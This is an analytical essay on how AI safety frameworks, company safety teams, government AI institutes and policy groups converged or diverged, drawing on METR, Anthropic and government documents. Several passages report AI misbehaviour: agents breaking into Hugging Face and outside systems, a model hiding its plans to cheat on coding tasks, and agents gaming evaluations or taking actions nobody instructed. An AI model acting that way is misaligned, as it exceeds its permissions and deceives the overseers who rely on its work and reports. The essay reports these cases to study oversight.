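A frontier safety framework is a company's set of promises to add certain safeguards before going further if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who helped METR develop and pitch the idea recalls that one goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that has promised not to train a model without them must have them ready before training can start.

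OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several did so shortly before the Paris summit. Four more companies signed later. METR counted twelve policies in December 2025, which leaves eight of the 20 signatories without one.

The Seoul commitment probably explains most of the later policies, because these companies had promised governments a policy by a set date and several met it, but it can't explain the first three. No law required any of the twelve policies when the companies first published them, although some companies may have expected one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have copied Anthropic, but METR was also promoting the idea, and the British government had asked leading companies to describe their safety policies before its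 own summit in November 2023. Eight of the promised policies are missing, which suggests that a public promise was not enough by itself.

Anthropic wanted other companies to copy its safety policy. In a post explaining the latest rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this a "race to the top" and counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight months.

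Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks hiring drives much of this copying. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This deliberately uses the pressures that DiMaggio and Powell described, and it may well work. But it favors practices that job candidates can easily see, such as a published policy, over less visible ones, such as a safety team's share of the computing power. Amodei has an interest in the argument, because he says the effect is strongest when the responsible company is in the lead, which gives Anthropic a reason to build the most capable models.

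### What the policies have in common

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Adding up METR's entries for each company shows how uneven the rest is:

| Company | Elements out of nine | Missing elements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 | None |
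| Amazon | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Conditions for halting release; testing for a model's full abilities |
| xAI | 6 | Conditions for halting development; testing for full abilities; timing of tests |
| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds; protecting models from theft; conditions for halting development; testing for full abilities |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting release; testing for full abilities; timing of tests |
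| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds; both kinds of halting condition; testing for full abilities; timing of tests |

If companies adopted these policies because they needed them, the companies with the most capable models should have the most complete policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit this pattern, but Amazon doesn't. Arb Research judged Amazon's models to be about two years behind in late 2025, yet Amazon's policy lacks only one element. xAI had much stronger models but a less complete policy. Need therefore predicts completeness rather poorly, as Tolbert and Zucker found for the later cities in their study of civil service rules. However, a company could be planning for models it hopes to build. METR also recorded only whether an element was present, so a vague sentence counts as much as a detailed procedure.

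Some companies adapted the template to their business. Cohere sells models to other companies, and its policy covers malware, insecure code, discriminatory outputs and child sexual exploitation. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others.

The policies also cover some dangers more than others. According to METR's list, eleven of the twelve address chemical or biological weapons, and six address AI that automates AI research. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI list misalignment or loss of control as a separate category. One likely reason is that there is no accepted test for hidden goals, whereas a company can ask biologists to grade a model's advice.

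This has probably affected research as well as paperwork. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons. Some other companies have since built similar ones. Researchers had something specific to build because of a policy document, whereas Meyer and Rowan would have expected staff to carry on as before, whatever the new documents said. The work is valuable, but it mainly protects against people misusing a model, and policies written around misuse could leave less attention for the risk of models with goals of their own.

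### What the laws changed

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice lets companies show that they are following the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. According to Arb Research, SB 53 applied to all five of the companies it reviewed in detail, and four had accepted at least the safety chapter of the European code, while Meta had refused to sign.

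Legal requirements now help keep the companies' safety policies alike, but lawmakers based those requirements partly on the companies' own policies, as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted. Anthropic had hoped from the start that its policy would influence legislation and says that it did. The laws are therefore only partly an outside pressure on the companies.

A company that must comply with its own safety framework also has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic meets its legal requirements partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode, called this a weaker alternative that contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. The separate document may protect ambitious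 targets, because a company that could be fined for missing them might stop setting any. But it also means that courts can enforce only the less demanding promises.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest safeguards are now only recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also replaced some firm commitments with public goals and grades its own progress toward them. It promised to publish a detailed risk report every three to six months.

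Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and stronger models were available by the time such trials finished. Second, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, no company could meet some of the higher standards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report's conclusion that protection against the most capable states' hackers was "currently not possible".

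The first reason involves learning from evidence, and the other two involve outside pressure on the company. All three are plausible. But a promise to stop is easy to make while the threshold is far away, and Anthropic found the thresholds unworkable as its models approached them.

Some earlier revisions also made the policy easier to follow, though they may have been sensible. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It said the delay had produced better tests and the longer interval would avoid rushed ones. In May 2025, it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its next security standard had to cover, and it activated the safeguards of that level the same month.

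Other changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also met some of the nonbinding goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic had aimed to match the combined efforts of hundreds of outside participants by January 2027, and it declared the goal complete in October 2026. Nonbinding goals can change what people work on, but a company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to reach.

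### Are companies weakening their terms together?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) worried that Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would give other companies an excuse. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI still preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

Companies had made their commitments depend on competitors' actions well before the rewrite. From October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said the company's own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without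 comparable safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

The three leading companies therefore converged on conditional promises within about six months. They may have copied each other, but they also compete for the same customers, and each would lose out if it alone stopped. Competition is enough to explain the convergence, even if no one cared about appearances.

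The companies have moved in different directions on particular risks. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories it tracks, and that September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. METR's December 2025 comparison is a useful baseline because it came just before Anthropic's rewrite, when eight companies still had conditions for halting development. If several of the other seven dropped those conditions soon after the rewrite, GovAI's fear would look justified.

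### Does practice match the policy?

Anthropic's risk reports describe what the company actually does, so they can be used to check for decoupling between policy and practice. An earlier pilot report rated the risk that the company's summer 2025 models would act on their own to help cause a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to low.

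Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in any case, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm. It lists several ways it could be wrong. For instance, the models might be better at acting in secret than it believes, or might notice more often that they are being tested.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version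 also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

This disagreement matters more than the shared conclusion. If models are safe because they can't do much harm, the safety team isn't the reason they are safe, and the protection will disappear as the models improve. Anthropic allows for this by treating the assessment as applying to particular models, so it must repeat the assessment for later ones.

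The review doesn't show simple decoupling. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to avoid inspecting their own results, but Anthropic wrote a long account of its own weaknesses and let critics read more of it than the public could. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it did neither and that they changed none of their conclusions. However, their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on what Anthropic had written, so they couldn't check whether staff followed the procedures Anthropic described.

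METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, but readers have to take the most important part of the assessment on trust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but said the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

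Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify many reviewers with ties like these. The ties have not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions. A more likely problem is that people with similar training and friends will overlook the same things.

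More independent reviewers would face a further difficulty. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could check. Meanwhile, outside review is spreading much as the policies did. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026). If outside review becomes standard before the methods are good, companies could end up with similar certificates that mean little.

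### What companies have given up

Because delays cost money, they are better evidence of a company's priorities than documents are. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Anthropic, whose models had also got into outside systems during tests, reported slowing some of its training to improve safety.

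On November 30 Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the next model will come out about six weeks late, in January, and that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

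It is hard to say how much this will cost Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news and that it had been facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, so a wish to repair its reputation could have contributed. Still, moving 100 people is a real change in what the company works on.

Anthropic's delay came nine months after it weakened its written commitment to stop. It did more than it still promised, which is the reverse of the usual decoupling between policy and practice. Someone who compared only the documents would have concluded that Anthropic was becoming less cautious throughout 2026.

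### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured.

In the team's best-known experiment, on scalable oversight, the researchers used a small, weak model in place of a human supervisor and trained a much stronger model on its answers, including the mistakes. The stronger model did considerably better than its supervisor, though worse than when it was trained on correct answers. This research was unusually forward-looking for a company, since no product needed it yet.

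Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and never delivered anything close to the promised share. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research.

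If those accounts are right, this is the clearest case of decoupling among the companies, because OpenAI got the public credit and kept most of the computing power for other things. It never published a schedule or figures that would show otherwise. Personal conflict may also have contributed to the team's end. Sutskever, its co-leader, had voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, which left the team in a weak position whatever it worked on.

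In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. According to Arb Research, OpenAI had many safety teams by late 2025 but no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda. A large part of its public safety work now appeared in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Work for a system card has to be finished by the model's release, which leaves less room for research that might take four years.

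The agenda partly survived elsewhere. Leike moved to Anthropic, where Arb Research lists him as leading a team on scalable alignment. Counting closed teams therefore overstates the field's loss, although one fewer company now supports this kind of work under its own leadership.

### OpenAI's change of corporate form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. In October 2025 it turned this arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

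Restructuring as a public benefit corporation made OpenAI more like Anthropic, which already had that form, but dependence on investors explains the change better than imitation does. The Japanese investor SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round in 2025 on terms that let it invest much less if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the plan only after OpenAI agreed to conditions that kept a safety committee under the nonprofit's authority. Not all other companies have followed, and xAI, which started as a public benefit corporation, dropped the status.

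OpenAI dissolved Superalignment 17 months before the restructuring, so the new legal structure did not cause the company's loss of interest in long-term safety research. A nonprofit board still formally controlled OpenAI at the time, but this did not protect the team. Competition for customers, staff and computing power was already strong, and OpenAI later changed its legal structure to suit the company it had become.

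### Why Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from sparse autoencoders because of negative results it published in March 2025. Lewis Smith and colleagues had tested whether the method helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that differed from the training examples. They compared it with a linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probe was nearly perfect, while the classifiers that used sparse autoencoders did worse on unfamiliar requests.

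Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues on the team described a broader change. They had become less hopeful about fully reverse-engineering a neural network, and proposed starting from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and checking progress on concrete tasks.

The team could cite specific evidence for giving up a method it had invested heavily in, whereas OpenAI published no research result to explain the end of Superalignment.

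Even so, Google, as the team's employer, could have influenced what counted as a good result, since it has an obvious use for a cheap way to catch harmful requests. Defenders of sparse autoencoders could reply that the method is meant to find things nobody thought to look for, which a test with known categories hardly measures. Nanda and colleagues' emphasis on concrete tasks is a sensible guard against self-deception, but a company would also welcome that emphasis from its researchers.

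Anthropic's interpretability team had much the same evidence but made a different choice. In 2025 it published two large studies that traced the steps of a model's computation using a method related to sparse autoencoders. If copying or commercial pressure fully determined these choices, two teams in such similar companies should not have diverged. They probably had different expectations about how complete an account of a model could be.

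### What a safety team gains and loses inside a company

Company researchers can do experiments that outsiders can't. In 2025, for example, an OpenAI team read the private written reasoning of a model in training and found explicit plans to cheat on coding tasks. When the researchers trained the model not to write such plans, it often went on cheating without writing them down. An outside group would have needed the unreleased model, its training setup and a lot of computing power. Company teams can also get a method into a product that millions of people use, as Anthropic did with its classifiers.

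Arb Research estimated in 2025 that safety staff made up less than 5 percent of employees at each of five leading AI companies, and less than 1 percent at one of them. Meta had gone furthest in merging safety with other work, describing it as "integrated into" research on capabilities. This integration may give safety researchers more influence on products, but it leaves nobody whose main job is to pursue questions that are inconvenient for the company.

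Companies can pull researchers towards useful work without ordering them to do it. Altman has said he rarely gets to tell researchers what to work on, but a company still decides whom to hire, which projects get scarce computing power, and what earns a promotion. A researcher with two good ideas will probably choose the one that can use the next model's training run and appear in its system card. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect model organisms, but this turned out to be partly wrong, so the pull can be resisted.

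If a company funds a safety project for years before it helps a product, or lets a safety team publish a result that embarrasses the company, that is better evidence of the team's independence than the number of safety staff. Companies could make independence easier to judge by reporting how much computing power each kind of safety research receives. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team was unusual because it specified an amount, which is also why people noticed when the company apparently didn't keep it.

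## Government institutes and policy groups

Ministers have more direct control over a government institute than most donors have over a nonprofit. They can replace its director, cut its budget or rewrite its mandate, and since 2025 the British and American governments have renamed theirs. DiMaggio and Powell expected dealings with the state to make organizations more alike. Governments also copy each other, and most of these institutes were created that way.

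### How the model spread

The British institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the Bletchley AI safety summit. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. By October 2024 IAPS had counted seven jurisdictions with similar institutes, and called this perhaps the first model of AI governance that different governments had adopted in much the same form.

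| Jurisdiction | Reported funding | Main activities |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million until 2030 | Evaluations, research, international coordination |
| United States | $10 million for 2024–25 | Evaluations, standards |
| Japan | Unclear | Evaluations, standards |
| European Union | €46.5 million to set up | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations |
| Singapore | $37 million to set up, in 2022 | Research |
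| Canada | C$50 million | Evaluations |
| France | Unclear | Research and innovation, evaluations |

The first three, which IAPS called the first wave, are technical bodies without regulatory power. The others fit that description less well. The EU's AI Office regulates the whole European market, although it also has a safety unit and tests models. Singapore gave the role to an existing research center. France put more weight on innovation, and IAPS thought France might start a second wave of institutes with that emphasis.

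Some of the differences probably come from where each government put its institute. The American institute works on standards and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The British one belongs to the science and technology ministry and does more research. Japan's is an exception, since it sits under a science council but also works on standards.

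IAPS did not try to explain why so many governments set up institutes. The speed at which they did so fits DiMaggio and Powell's prediction that a field with few models to copy will converge quickly, because in 2023 the British institute was nearly the only model available. The summits also gave governments an occasion to announce something. IAPS expected the Singaporean and European bodies to represent their jurisdictions when an international network of institutes first met in November 2024. A government without an institute would have had nobody obvious to send, which was a practical reason to create one. The free schools that DiMaggio and Powell described named a principal for much the same reason.

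### Britain drops "safety"

On February 14, 2025, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a government press release issued that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, added that it had focused on security from the start.

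The mandate did change somewhat. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that other programs in his department would deal with bias. He had also told the institute to test models of any origin, open or closed.

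Leaving out bias probably made little difference to the institute's work, because the institute seems to have made that choice before the government made it official. Four months before the renaming, IAPS was already reporting complaints that the first institutes might neglect fairness and bias. The criminal misuse team, however, was new.

Another passage in Kyle's letter is more relevant to concerns about misaligned AI. He warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. The institute continued to work on such risks. Arb Research's late-2025 review lists it among the organizations working on AI control, and the institute started a large alignment fund five months after its name changed.

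The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group often critical of the AI industry, was more suspicious. It concluded from the government institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI. The official documents describe the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess the risks of advanced models, so AI Now's conclusion rests largely on inference.

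The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services, and included a warm statement from Amodei. Although a different government unit made the agreement, it is a concern because the same ministers now oversee the testing of Anthropic's models and hope that the company will help the economy grow. IAPS had already noted worries that the institutes' closeness to companies could affect their impartiality.

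### America changes the name twice

The American change came on June 3, 2025, and its political purpose was more obvious. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He also promised, as MeriTalk reports, that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

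In an opinion piece, Paulo Carvao (2025) described the new name as a sign of a real change, from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The center's mandate partly supports this. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official page as of November 2026, lists tasks such as comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors in foreign models, and guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

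The same page tells the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Hacking skills are much easier to demonstrate than hidden goals, so a mandate like this could push research away from misalignment without anyone deciding that misalignment doesn't matter. The words "such as" leave the center some room to work on other risks, though.

The center has used that room to work on problems close to those that alignment researchers worry about, and it took them up once they could be demonstrated. In October 2026, it and two security agencies issued NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. The center's research blog has also covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

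Much of the center's other recent work follows the mandate closely. In 2026 it evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. NIST has also recently announced an agreement to support testing of AI that federal agencies buy, a joint exercise with the British institute, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI increases what a person can do. The public can comment on the draft until February 22, 2027.

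Little besides the name changed when the center took its third name. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order that made "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). By October the center was calling itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, presumably because of the order. Its job description is the same as in June 2025, "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems" (NIST, 2025), except that "SI" has replaced "AI". In American government documents, "super intelligence" therefore now means AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability. Keyword counts of these documents will show a sudden rise in superintelligence research because of the new terminology.

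### Who runs the American center

Changes in leadership and publishing may matter more than the names. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also run the center since then. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report published by ABC News, also cites two former government officials who said that officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

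Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the move could politicize the center's findings or lead it to soften them to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

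The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking why in August. The center still publishes some work, since the October guidance and the new draft are both public. The members of Congress asked about reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. If the center keeps publishing general guidance but withholds test results on American models, outsiders will see that it is active but learn little about whether the models are safe. As of September, the White House had also not released its voluntary framework for testing advanced models, though *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) says the White House had finalized it in August.

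The budgets have also diverged. The American center still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. That implies a British budget of about $80 million a year, roughly four times what the institute would get if £100 million had to last from 2023 to 2030. Both governments dropped "safety" from the name within four months of each other, but only the British government paid for a large research organization afterwards.

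The institutes' names have diverged, but much of their technical work remains similar. This is nearly the opposite of what Meyer and Rowan expected, which was that organizations would look alike on paper and differ in practice. The British and American bodies have changed their names, and the international network has become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, while Japan and South Korea still had "AI safety institutes" in May 2026. Yet the British and American institutes test models together, and Japan AISI's framework for responding to AI incidents starts from the same kind of NIST guidance for ordinary computer security as the American document. The Japanese framework argues that ordinary guidance doesn't cover a system whose reasons nobody can observe.

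Shared learning could easily explain this convergence in agenda, since AI agents had caused real incidents in 2026. The use of one American template suggests that each institute's approach also depends on what was already available to copy.

### Public money for less usual research

Dealing with the state does not necessarily narrow research. Britain, for example, has two programs that fund something close to alignment theory.

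The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Its partners included Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the Canadian institute. The project offered grants of up to £1 million and invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory, cryptography, game theory and cognitive science, as well as from interpretability and control. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and 60 projects in eight countries had won grants in the first round.

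ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, committed £59 million to a program called Safeguarded AI. Its researchers want to describe part of the world mathematically, specify what would count as safe, and check that an AI system's actions stay within those limits. This is a form of safety by design, an area where Delaney and colleagues found little or no work from the leading companies.

These programs show that a government can support unusual work, but they don't refute DiMaggio and Powell's theory. Parliament set up ARIA to back risky research and exempted it from freedom of information law and some public purchasing rules. The theory would lead us to expect exceptions at an agency that is free of some of the state's general rules. The Alignment Project isn't purely public, since part of its money comes from companies that build AI.

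Both programs also pay outsiders, which makes the unusual work easier to stop because a minister can let a grant program expire without firing anyone. Some of the British institute's own alignment researchers left in 2026 to start Resolution.

The subjects of the 60 projects would show whether the program was as broad as its call. It was narrower if the institute advertised for cryptographers and complexity theorists but gave most of the grants to people running experiments on language models. The institute has the records to settle this by comparing applications with awards. Another good test is whether the theorists among the grantees keep working on alignment after their grants end.

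### What the experts agreed on in Singapore

Governments also influence research by bringing experts together to agree on priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed a two-day meeting in May. Singapore's media and technology regulator helped write it and run the secretariat, alongside the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit.

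The contributors included people from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office and an Indian ministry. None came from an American government body, although the big American AI companies took part. Elham Tabassi, who co-wrote a NIST plan for AI standards in 2024, represented the Brookings Institution. Seven of the contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, including Jaan Tallinn. No one came from the theoretical groups MIRI, ARC and Timaeus or from the more empirical METR and Redwood, so the organizers may not have overlooked theorists in particular.

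The agenda has four parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and making society more resilient. Resilience became a separate part in 2026 because growing misuse had convinced the contributors that prevention alone was not enough. A section for policymakers sorts the research into seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health, AI agents in the economy, models that anyone can download, and loss of control.

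This is broader than the companies' published research. It covers interactions between many AI agents, on which Delaney and colleagues found almost no company research, and harm to vulnerable users, which Strauss and colleagues found that companies and universities mostly ignored. It also includes a request for evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

The agenda is so broad that it gives little guidance on what to put first. The first six policy areas alone contain nearly 30 priorities, and the agenda neither ranks the areas nor suggests how to divide money or people between them. An expert in biological weapons and an expert in chatbot addiction can easily sign the same list if neither has to give anything up. The contributors also took part as individuals, so their employers have not committed to anything.

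The agenda also deliberately leaves out some questions, such as whether companies should build superintelligence at all, because it covers technical research and does not claim to be a policy document. It does say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If this is right, part of the problem is that companies don't apply what researchers already know, and a better list of research topics won't fix that.

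The agenda's list of topics could still narrow the field if funders and ministries use it to decide what counts as safety research. Applicants whose topics are listed can now tell a cautious official that experts from 13 countries consider their work urgent, which gives them an advantage over anyone whose idea fits none of the headings. One could check for narrowing by comparing the topics of government grants before and after each edition of the agenda.

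### Speaking the officials' language

Policy groups need officials to listen to them, which gives them a reason to sound like the officials. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that safety advocates should diversify their pitches and their institutions.

If several policy groups make different arguments to different politicians, a change of government is less likely to shut all of them out at once. The US AI Safety Institute opened under President Biden, and nineteen months later a new administration treated the word "safety" as a liability. An advocate who had argued for safety only in the Biden administration's terms would have had trouble getting a meeting.

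A policy group that praises competition with China to one party and international cooperation to the other will look insincere to both, so political variety has to come from separate groups with different people and probably different donors. Good Ventures, the field's main donor, has limited that variety because it won't fund some conservative groups.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit in Washington, spoke in officials' terms when Lutnick renamed the American institute. MacKenzie published the group's response in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission" and linked it to American leadership in AI. The group also pointed out that NIST's work on advanced AI had begun in Trump's first term, and Carson agreed with the administration that "innovation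 and security must go hand in hand".

Carson then asked lawmakers to give the center enough resources and authority to do its job. The praise may have been sincere, but it was also a sensible way to introduce a request for money to test AI models. Lutnick had just attacked regulation, and Carson described the center in terms they could both accept.

The group may have talked about innovation and security in the same way under Biden, so this doesn't prove that it changed its message. Documenting a change would require comparing its statements on the same subject before and after January 2025, and preferably finding an email or a staff member that explains the difference. Francis had that kind of evidence for the NAACP.

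A lobbyist would probably answer that translating aims into officials' terms is simply how policy gets made. Officials have their own goals and bosses, and they will support a proposal only if they can explain how it serves those goals. The British renaming supports this view. Kyle described the institute's purpose in terms of crime and national security, but in the same letter he also mentioned the danger from models themselves. Researchers working on AI control could continue under the new name, probably with a stronger claim to public money.

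But some aims are hard to present as security policy. Testing whether models help terrorists fits easily, as does a rule that the government buy only AI it has tested. MIRI's demand for an international halt is much harder to present to an administration that wants to lead the world in AI. Alignment theory is similarly hard to fit into a mandate that emphasizes demonstrable risks. If every group makes only the requests that officials readily accept, officials will never hear the others and may conclude that no serious person makes them.

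A group's policy requests are better evidence of whether its agenda has changed than its vocabulary is. A group that asked for independent testing under Biden and still asks for it under Trump has reworded its message, even if the rest of its language is different. But if a group once wanted limits on dangerous training runs and now asks only for faster government adoption of AI, its agenda has changed. Researchers could make this comparison without access to private files, because statements, consultation responses and testimony are mostly public.

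## When a field gains or loses by working on the same problems

A field can put too many people on its best idea. The hundredth researcher on a popular direction may add less than the first researcher on a weaker one, so researchers can each make a sensible choice and still divide the field's effort badly. Philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of this problem. The models can't determine how many people should work on agent foundations, but they show what someone must believe to conclude that a field has converged too much.

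### Dividing a hundred researchers

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists looking for the structure of a very important molecule. They could use X-rays, or guess and build toy models. Everyone agreed that a single chemist had a better chance with X-rays, so they all used X-rays, but only the toy models would have worked.

Each chemist in the story makes a reasonable choice, and the community still fails. Kitcher also gave a real example from the 1920s and 1930s, when geologists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, which may have been unreasonable but was good for geology.

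In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited people, and k is how quickly extra people help. Each new person adds less than the one before.

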